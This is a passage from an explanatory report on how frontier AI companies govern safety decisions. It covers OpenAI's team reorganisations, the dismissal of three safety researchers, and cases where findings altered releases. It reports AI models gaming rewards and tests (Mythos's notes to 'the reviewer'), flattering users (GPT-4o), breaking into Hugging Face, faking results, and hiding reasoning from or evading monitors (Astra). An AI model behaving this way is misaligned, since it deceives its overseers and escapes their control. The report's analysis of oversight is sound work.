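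Under the Code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and let employees challenge decisions without retaliation. A company would fall short of the Code if the executive who monitors risk had a clear job description but no staff.

Kaplan's two roles might conflict with the separation, because his work as chief science officer could count as research that creates risk. Anthropic could satisfy the Code by giving the monitoring duty to someone else, so his appointment doesn't prove a breach. Meta declined to sign the Code and has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes these duties.

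California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they review test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance makes sure this happens. The law lets each developer choose who decides. A company could comply by giving every decision to its chief executive, as long as it described the arrangement and kept to it.

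SB 53 also gives some safety staff another way to warn company leaders. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report a danger anonymously, and the company must share such reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If launch is three weeks away, there is only about a 23 percent chance (3 ÷ 13 weeks) that the next quarterly report will arrive in time, unless the company passes the warning on sooner. The 11 faked results might not count as a serious enough danger in any case.

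### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared 12 companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. The governance criteria covered decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

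Stelling and colleagues gave the companies overall scores ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would have scored 54 percent overall, and 75, 54, 47 and 39 percent in the four areas. These four figures average 53.75 percent, which suggests that the areas carried equal weight.

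The gap between that combined best and the median company, which scored 20 percent, was widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. Appointing a risk officer requires no scientific discovery, yet the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent on that criterion, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25, and the rest scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for internal audit.

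Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto. When a company doesn't say who decides, a researcher can't know whom to appeal to.

A low score is only weak evidence that a company decides badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that published commitments may not match what companies do, that they scored whether a commitment existed and not how good it was, and that scoring takes judgement. A company could earn points for a risk committee that meets once a year and approves everything, while another could score nothing even though everyone follows its head of safety's decisions, because no document mentions her role.

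The scores can also miss powers set out in other documents. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, gets its explicit power to override the thresholds from agreements with two states, not from the Preparedness Framework. All six researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes this kind of risk management, and they based their criteria on a framework that three of them had helped to write. Companies might reasonably dispute some of the criteria, but it would be harder to dispute that a framework should identify who can stop a release.

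### Teams, advisers and single deciders

The table compares the formal routes. It describes the frameworks as the companies published them in 2025, except for the additions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Is dissent recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff assess; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee; board | Reasons are, dissent is not mentioned |
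| Anthropic | Staff write the report; internal and outside experts comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Since 2026, board and Trust must approve reports that rely on marginal risk | Feedback goes to the board and Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Testing staff prepare a plan and safety case | One or more councils | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Amazon | Testing team reports results above a threshold | Senior leaders | Not stated | Not mentioned |
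| Microsoft | Staff assess and recommend | Executives for AI governance or delegates | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Leadership team | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| xAI | Risk owners manage each danger | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides on a model's release with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee sits above both. The Safety Advisory Group brings several functions together, but it isn't an integrated decision team because the chief executive can reject its advice or act without it. The board committee can make decisions, but it isn't an integrated decision team either because its members don't come from the product, engineering and safety departments.

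On paper, Google DeepMind comes closest to an integrated decision team, because its councils approve plans rather than only advising on them. Whether they qualify depends on who sits on them and whether the safety members have a real say, and the framework doesn't specify either. Amazon's senior leaders could also form such a team if the chief security officer took part in the decision as well as receiving the report. Meta's leadership team might be one, but its framework doesn't specify that the team includes anyone responsible for safety. Microsoft leaves the decision to a few executives or their delegates, who may act together or alone. xAI's published rules have too little detail to classify.

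Under Anthropic's 2025 arrangement, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was responsible for the safety policy, had to decide on a release together. The officer could therefore presumably block a release by refusing to agree. That would give him more power than the head of safety has with one vote among four, provided he is willing to refuse a chief executive with whom he founded the company.

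## What happened when AI companies reorganised their safety teams?

A safety framework assigns tasks to particular posts and teams, but a company can reorganise these without changing the framework. OpenAI is the best-documented case because it has done this so often. From 2023 it set up at least five teams to work on the safety of its models or on its mission. By August 2026 it had closed three of them, moved one under a research executive, and was publicly disputing a report that it had closed a fifth.

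### Five teams in three years

In 2023 OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and divided the work among three groups, according to a report by The Information cited in techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Two more teams followed.

| Team | Its work | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | How to control AI more capable than people | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, when both its leaders left | Other teams |
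| AGI Readiness | Whether OpenAI and the wider world were ready for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader left | The chief economist took part of it, other departments the rest |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 | Its seven staff joined other teams |
| Safety Systems | Releasing models safely | In July 2026 it came under a vice-president of research and safety | It kept its work |
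| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | In dispute since August 2026 | Separate leaders cover each danger |

Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, complained as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* mentions an earlier report that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. If that report is correct, Superalignment had lost much of its ability to produce findings before OpenAI disbanded it.

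Some safety staff also left OpenAI altogether. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of staff working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Kokotajlo's figure depends on whom he counted, but losing about half the staff would leave fewer people to read transcripts.

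Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, resigned partly over limits on what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reported in October that he told colleagues which work would go to the new chief economist but not where the rest of the staff were going. The end of Mission Alignment probably mattered least for safety findings. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group that promoted the company's mission, and the group's head, Joshua Achiam, stayed on for a few months as "chief futurist".

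Preparedness is the most important of the five here, because it tested models for the dangers that OpenAI's framework covers. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research post in July 2024. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. That is one person's opinion, but if it's correct, his successor took over the job without having his influence.

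The successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down within a year and became an intern on a team building healthcare products. He said he wanted to write software again after years in management. His move is a rare public example of someone going from safety management to product work, but it wasn't rotation because he had no fixed date for coming back.

When Obsolete asked about Candela's move in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership would change every year. Sandhini Agarwal, a long-serving employee, chaired the group at the time. The spokesperson added that several teams now shared the preparedness work. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so scattered that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

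### The July 2026 merger

In July 2026 OpenAI placed all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, and made her vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) described a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the change. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head and would report to Glaese.

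Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after much shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. In a statement to WIRED, he argued that safety needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The argument about speed is a good one. If a separate safety team needs three weeks to learn about a new model and set up its tests, that takes up a quarter of a twelve-week release cycle but three-quarters of a four-week one. Researchers who already sit with the developers might need only a few days.

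But Chen was clearer about when safety researchers would be involved than about how much power they would have. A "more direct role" in a launch decision could mean a veto, a vote or an invitation to the meeting, and he didn't say which. He also didn't say who would control the pay of a researcher who objected. The merger also lets Glaese settle conflicts between research progress and safety before anyone outside her organisation hears of them.

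aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a little-known newsletter, makes this objection most directly and adds that Glaese reports to Chen. WIRED's article doesn't confirm that. If it's true, a safety researcher's concern now goes up through Jain and Glaese to the executive in charge of making the models better. On the other hand, Glaese ran alignment research, so she should understand the findings herself. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader once before in the previous two years, which suggests that the earlier attempt hadn't lasted or hadn't gone far enough.

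OpenAI can't have merged the teams in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, because WIRED reported the merger on 10 July, the day before the main break-in began. The merger also can't have caused warnings to go astray in May and June. If anything, that failure supports Chen's complaint about coordination, since one group of employees knew about the agents' message board and another didn't.

Heidecke's reasons for leaving are not public. WIRED reported that his departure followed the reorganisation, but did not say that he opposed it. Achiam told colleagues the same week that he was also leaving, after nine years. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal left in July, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* says she was reportedly the company's only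 dedicated ethicist, but reasonably warns against assuming that these people left over a shared disagreement.

OpenAI lost several people who knew how it made safety decisions just as it was changing that process. A researcher with an urgent finding in August had to persuade new managers who were still learning their jobs.

### Did OpenAI close the Preparedness team?

On 17 August, several outlets relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's areas, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity.

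"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The spokesperson did not name those leaders. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. Constantin (2026) added the denial to the top of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, which was based on the Financial Times report, and admitted that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

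Both sides say that the safety work continues and that different people lead it for different dangers. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, though this is partly a disagreement about wording.

Another question is whether anyone has the job of looking at all the dangers together. Constantin wrote that no single team now had that job. According to OpenAI, Jain has it, but she is also responsible for the rest of safety systems. The previous head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February. OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Scandinaro would now concentrate on AI that improves itself, according to an Italian report, Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. In its denial, OpenAI did not mention a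 new head of Preparedness.

A model could pass each leader's review and still be dangerous overall. It might be slightly too weak at hacking to worry the cybersecurity leader and slightly too weak at research to worry the leader responsible for self-improvement, but good enough at both to break into the computers that train its successor. Findings outside all three areas, such as the 11 faked results, might not be any leader's responsibility.

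The change in July may also have been smaller than the Financial Times report suggested, because OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared preparedness work. Perhaps Scandinaro reunited that work and OpenAI then dispersed it again, or perhaps it was never really unified. A list of who worked on preparedness in June and in August, with their managers and computing budgets, would settle most of this.

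Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring in much the same terms as Chen. He said more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* also quotes a source who told the Financial Times about "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company wasn't focused enough. One anonymous source can't show what most staff think, and the wave of executive departures at the time could have made people anxious even without the change to Preparedness.

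### How to tell whether integration worked

OpenAI could use its own records to test Chen's promise of an earlier and more direct role for safety. If the promise has been kept, safety staff should be seeing training plans and testing models sooner than they did before July, and more of their findings should be leading to changes. OpenAI could publish the overall figures without revealing anything about a particular model.

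The totals would still need careful reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety staff used to report 20 serious problems per model, typically three weeks before launch, and that five led to a change. After the merger they report 12, typically ten weeks before launch, and nine lead to a change. The company now hears about problems earlier and acts on more of them, which suggests the merger helped, but staff also report eight fewer. The drop may be because the engineers are building better models, or because the researchers have stopped reporting things that annoy the people they now work with.

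Outside testers can help to separate these explanations. Suppose they examine the same model without seeing the staff's reports and find 10 serious problems. If staff had already reported eight of those 10, they are probably reporting about 80 percent of all serious problems, so the 12 they reported suggest a total of 15 (12 ÷ 0.8). If they had reported only four, the figure is 40 percent and the total is about 30, which means about 18 serious problems never reached a written report.

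Ecologists estimate animal numbers in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes the two searches are independent, but staff and outsiders will tend to miss the same hard-to-find problems, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. The method is still a better check than asking people whether they feel free to speak. OpenAI could ask the four organisations it announced in November 2026, including METR, to do this for every major model, as long as they record their findings before discussing them with staff.

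The comparison with earlier models will be poor whatever OpenAI publishes. Within a few months of the merger, the company also changed its monitoring and escalation rules after the Hugging Face break-in, lost several safety leaders and sped up its releases. It will therefore be hard to tell whether the merger or one of these other changes caused any improvement or decline. OpenAI could have made a better comparison possible by at first moving the safety researchers for only one family of models.

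Averages could also hide the cases people worry about most. Integration might help with 19 out of 20 problems, which engineers are happy to fix, but fail with the one that threatens a launch. For those cases, it would be more useful to know how often a safety leader asked for a delay, who refused and why.

### Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic

Microsoft broke up a central team before OpenAI did, and it also said that the work would continue closer to the products. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI, had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other teams and left about seven, and in March 2023 it eliminated the rest during wider layoffs, Platformer reported at the time.

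Platformer had a recording of the October meeting, in which John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He said the team's work was moving into the product teams, not disappearing. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in product groups. Former members of the team thought their job had been to turn those rules into designs, and that nobody now did it. Both accounts could be true, because the extra staff in product groups may not do the former team's work.

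Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of the staff moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. The company said they would continue to support responsible development across Meta. Less than two years later, Reuters found internal guidelines that let Meta's chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Nobody has shown that the old team would have seen those guidelines, let alone stopped them. But having more specialists near the products evidently didn't prevent Meta from adopting a bad rule.

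Google took a more mixed approach in April 2024. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, to be closer to where the company builds its models, and moved other responsibility teams to a central trust and safety group. This is closer to the division of work that the banking evidence supports, in which some people help build the model and others check it from elsewhere. Whether it works that way depends on whether the central group can delay a launch, which is unclear from the announcement.

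Google DeepMind had also set up an organisation for AI safety and alignment that February, with a new team working on AGI. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A new chief executive can change how much attention safety researchers get without reorganising any teams, so the organisation chart alone won't show the effect of his departure.

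Anthropic's changes are harder to follow from outside. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. This changed who held the post but not the structure around it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so they may have seen less need to rearrange their teams. The company may also have fewer leaks. OpenAI looks exceptionally unstable in this comparison partly because reporters have covered it so closely.

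### Influence that depends on knowing people

Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI in 19 organisations, and the findings help explain why reorganisations can do damage even when every employee keeps a job. The work was mostly reactive, often starting after bad publicity, and much of it depended on individuals who took it on without clear authority or reward. The interviewees hoped companies would eventually build it into ordinary product development and hold people accountable for it.

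Deng and colleagues (2023) ran interviews and design workshops with 23 people from 17 companies who worked with other departments on the fairness of AI systems. They found that some people acted as bridges by explaining fairness to engineers in engineering terms, and sometimes by attaching it to a requirement the product already had to meet, such as privacy. A safety researcher might do the same by presenting the 11 faked results as a breach of a reliability promise to customers, which the product team already has to take seriously.

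Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into products. Launch schedules left little time for ethics work, which was also hard to measure in companies that rewarded measurable results. Frequent reorganisations made both problems worse, because the workers kept losing the colleagues whose knowledge and goodwill they relied on. Raising concerns was personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds.

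That finding about reorganisations fits OpenAI well. Suppose a researcher relies on ten people in other teams to tell her about new models and take her calls, and she loses 30% of these contacts in each reorganisation. After three reorganisations she would have three or four left (10 × 0.7³ ≈ 3.4), unless she made new ones. She will make some, and a merger like OpenAI's should introduce her to developers she didn't know. The loss is therefore probably worst in the first months after a reorganisation, and worst of all in a company that reorganises again before people have got to know one another.

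These studies are small, and the people who agreed to talk may be more frustrated than average. Most worked on fairness and ethics rather than on whether a model might escape its test environment. Safety researchers at frontier companies probably have more status than the ethics staff did, because many can also build models. But several of the leaders in this section also had high status, and their teams were still short-lived.

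### Three dismissals in October

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. All three had recently expressed alarm about AI in public, and Korbak had spent months arguing that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read it to catch misbehaviour, but they could no longer do so if newer models stopped reasoning in readable text.

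The two accounts of the dismissals differ sharply. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then walked him out. He was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He was given no details and nothing in writing. Balesni understood that OpenAI was accusing him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts by all three. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, their letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

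OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations of the company's policies on sensitive information. They also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that the three had been free to challenge its ideas. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

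Outsiders can't tell which account is true. OpenAI may have found something serious that it can't describe without harming someone's privacy or exposing company secrets. Or it may have enforced a vague rule more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. Even the researchers may not know which, if, as they say, nobody told them the details.

The episode has precedents. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner has said he was really dismissed for taking a security concern to the board. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its ethical AI team, for moving confidential files out of the company. Her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, had left two months earlier in a dispute over a research paper. Gebru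 said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In each case the company cited rules about information or conduct, and the employee or their supporters suspected another motive. Safety and ethics staff may be especially exposed to such disputes because their jobs often involve working with outsiders.

The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee and other oversight groups. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with researchers elsewhere. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, and in November it announced arrangements with METR and three other organisations. Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but so far that has not happened.

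The three also feared that messages about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is completely true, because the suspicion that OpenAI might punish dissent can be enough to keep a researcher quiet. In the earlier example, a researcher valued objecting at 2 and counted career damage as a loss of 5, so she would object if she thought the chance of damage was below 40 percent (2 ÷ 5). If she now imagines a guard walking her out and counts that as a loss of 20, she will object only if she thinks the chance is below 10 percent (2 ÷ 20).

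Secrecy about the reason makes this worse, because she can't tell which behaviour to avoid. If OpenAI had said that someone copied a particular kind of file, she could leave such files alone and keep objecting. Instead she may avoid METR, sensitive topics and public criticism. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary critical of the company, thezvi singles out the letter's request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That emphasis seems right, since such rules would protect the company's secrets and the people who have to talk to METR next.

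OpenAI could also let someone outside management check its reasons. A member of the Safety and Security Committee could privately review the investigation and tell staff whether the breach was real and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way. The committee would not have to publish any details, and a researcher with 11 worrying transcripts would not have to rely solely on her managers' account.

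## When have safety findings changed an AI company's decision?

A company can reorganise its safety staff, or even lose some of them, and still act on what the others find. Cases in which a finding changed a decision are therefore more direct evidence than staffing changes. The table lists the best-documented cases at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025, including one release that went ahead despite testers' doubts.

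| Case | Finding | Route and decider | Outcome | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off | Testers' comments reached the launch decision; OpenAI named no decider | OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it | Who decided |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could no longer rule out serious help with making weapons | Tests under its safety framework, then the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Release with stricter safeguards | Whether anyone wanted a delay |
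| Claude Mythos Preview, February–April 2026 | Gaming of rewards in training; great skill at hacking | Monitoring and tests; no named decider | Anthropic discarded three days of training and later limited access | Who decided, and how much the model's running costs mattered |
| OpenAI's delayed releases, before mid-May 2026 | Unknown | Safety and Security Committee | Two formal requests for delay; other delays after requests for data | Which models, when, why and for how long |
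| Astra, August–September 2026 | Possible, then confirmed, "Critical" hacking ability | Tests and expert assessments; no named decider | OpenAI paused some work, then released the model with more safeguards | Who ordered the pause, and the committee's part in it |

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

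According to an account OpenAI published on 2 May, the update had done well before launch in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model felt that something was slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

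OpenAI therefore had the warning, but weighed it against evidence that looked stronger than it was. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the training that kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test measured much the same thing as those ratings, and people often like flattery, so the test was badly suited to catching sycophancy.

Some invented figures illustrate how weak the A/B result was as evidence. Suppose 10 percent of updates are badly sycophantic, and 90 percent of those pass the A/B test, compared with 80 percent of sound updates. An update that passes then has an 11 percent chance of being sycophantic, up from 10 percent. If testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the sycophantic updates and 15 percent of the sound ones, an update that passes but makes them uneasy has a 33 percent chance of being sycophantic (0.054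 ÷ 0.162). Two out of three such updates would still be sound, so scrapping them all would be excessive, but another week of testing would be reasonable.

OpenAI changed its launch rules. It promised to treat deception, unreliability, false statements and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, give testers' judgement more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some models early.

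These rules matter for the invented software-repair model because its 11 faked results might fall outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but clearly involve deception or unreliability. However, OpenAI did not say who would give the approval, so a tester with doubts still would not know whom to convince.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic handled doubt differently when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for the first time. Holod's *Топ-менеджеры ИИ-компаний увольняются из-за страха уничтожить человечество* (2025) describes this level as the third of four.

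Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out, as they had for earlier models, that Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The company had not established that the model needed more protections, but it considered that doubt enough reason to add filters against requests for such help and to make the model harder to steal.

The decision was probably easier because Anthropic had warned in February 2025 that its next model might well need the higher level, which gave staff three months to prepare. The finding changed the conditions of the release but did not obviously threaten its date, whereas the 11 faked results would.

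Anthropic did not fully carry out its May 2025 decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges in those eleven months. Nearly all of the exchanges were presumably harmless, but anyone who had checked only whether Anthropic's leaders made a cautious decision would have missed the gap.

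### Claude Mythos in training and in use

Some findings change a model before anyone discusses releasing it. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to score well on a measure meant to reward honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the model these habits, and resumed from an earlier version.

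By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its staff could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its main training tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty and put them back only after repairing them. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

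The same month, its security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from training models to safeguards and security. These reassignments are closer to planned rotation than anything else a frontier company has described, although they did not move safety researchers into management. Each team could return to its old work only after meeting set criteria, rather than on a fixed date.

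On 7 April, Anthropic published a risk assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It also released the finished model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. These organisations could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

Safety may not have been Anthropic's only reason for restricting access. The company had described the model as very expensive to run and was trying to make it more efficient before a general release, so the restriction probably cost it fewer sales than restricting a cheaper model would have. In June it released a safer version, and Dianne Penn, a head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" than usual. By September, Anthropic was updating its models partly in response to complaints that they refused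 too much, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Delays requested by OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but for a long time outsiders did not know whether it had ever tried to. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings (Fortune, 2025).

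Kolter answered the question in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying a model. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

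The delays caused by questions may be the more informative part of the testimony. They suggest that releases wait for the committee's review. If so, the committee can gain time by asking for information it needs, without having to win an argument. A request for data is also easier for company leaders to accept than a refusal, because nobody has yet claimed that the model is dangerous.

The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's leaders respect the committee, or that its part-time members asked only for delays the company could easily accept. The testimony is consistent with either a two-day wait for a missing table or a two-month wait for a new safeguard. Judging how often the committee objects also requires knowing the total number of reviews, because two formal requests would be a lot in ten reviews but very few in a hundred.

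Kolter had reason to present the committee as effective, since OpenAI was defending itself in the case. But he was under oath, and he gave a specific number that other witnesses or documents could have contradicted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has delayed models, but weak evidence of how much the delays affected their safety.

### Astra's pause and release

OpenAI published much more about Astra, partly because it explained the pause while the pause was still in effect. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of testing, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber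 capabilities* (2026) announced the conclusion the next day. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the security improvements the company made during the pause. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

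More tests removed most of the doubt about Astra's abilities. The model scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In a separate expert assessment, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

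The released version had additional safeguards. On tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors checked its reasoning and actions and could stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work on defending computer systems.

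OpenAI also checked whether Astra would repeat what happened at Hugging Face. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the test around an incident it already understood. On 9 September, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to add that finding no failures in such tests did not prove the model reliable elsewhere.

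OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers instructed it to evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed these findings, promised to keep investigating, and released the model anyway. It argued that Astra was better behaved overall and that most of the evasion occurred only when researchers asked for it.

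The Preparedness Framework's rule on stopping development at the Critical level clearly influenced the pause. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework did not specify the safeguards needed to restart. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but instead worked them out during the pause. It was therefore setting the conditions for restarting while trying to meet them, with a nearly finished model on hold.

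The length of the delay is also uncertain because OpenAI had not published an earlier release date. Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release.

### Staff doubts in November

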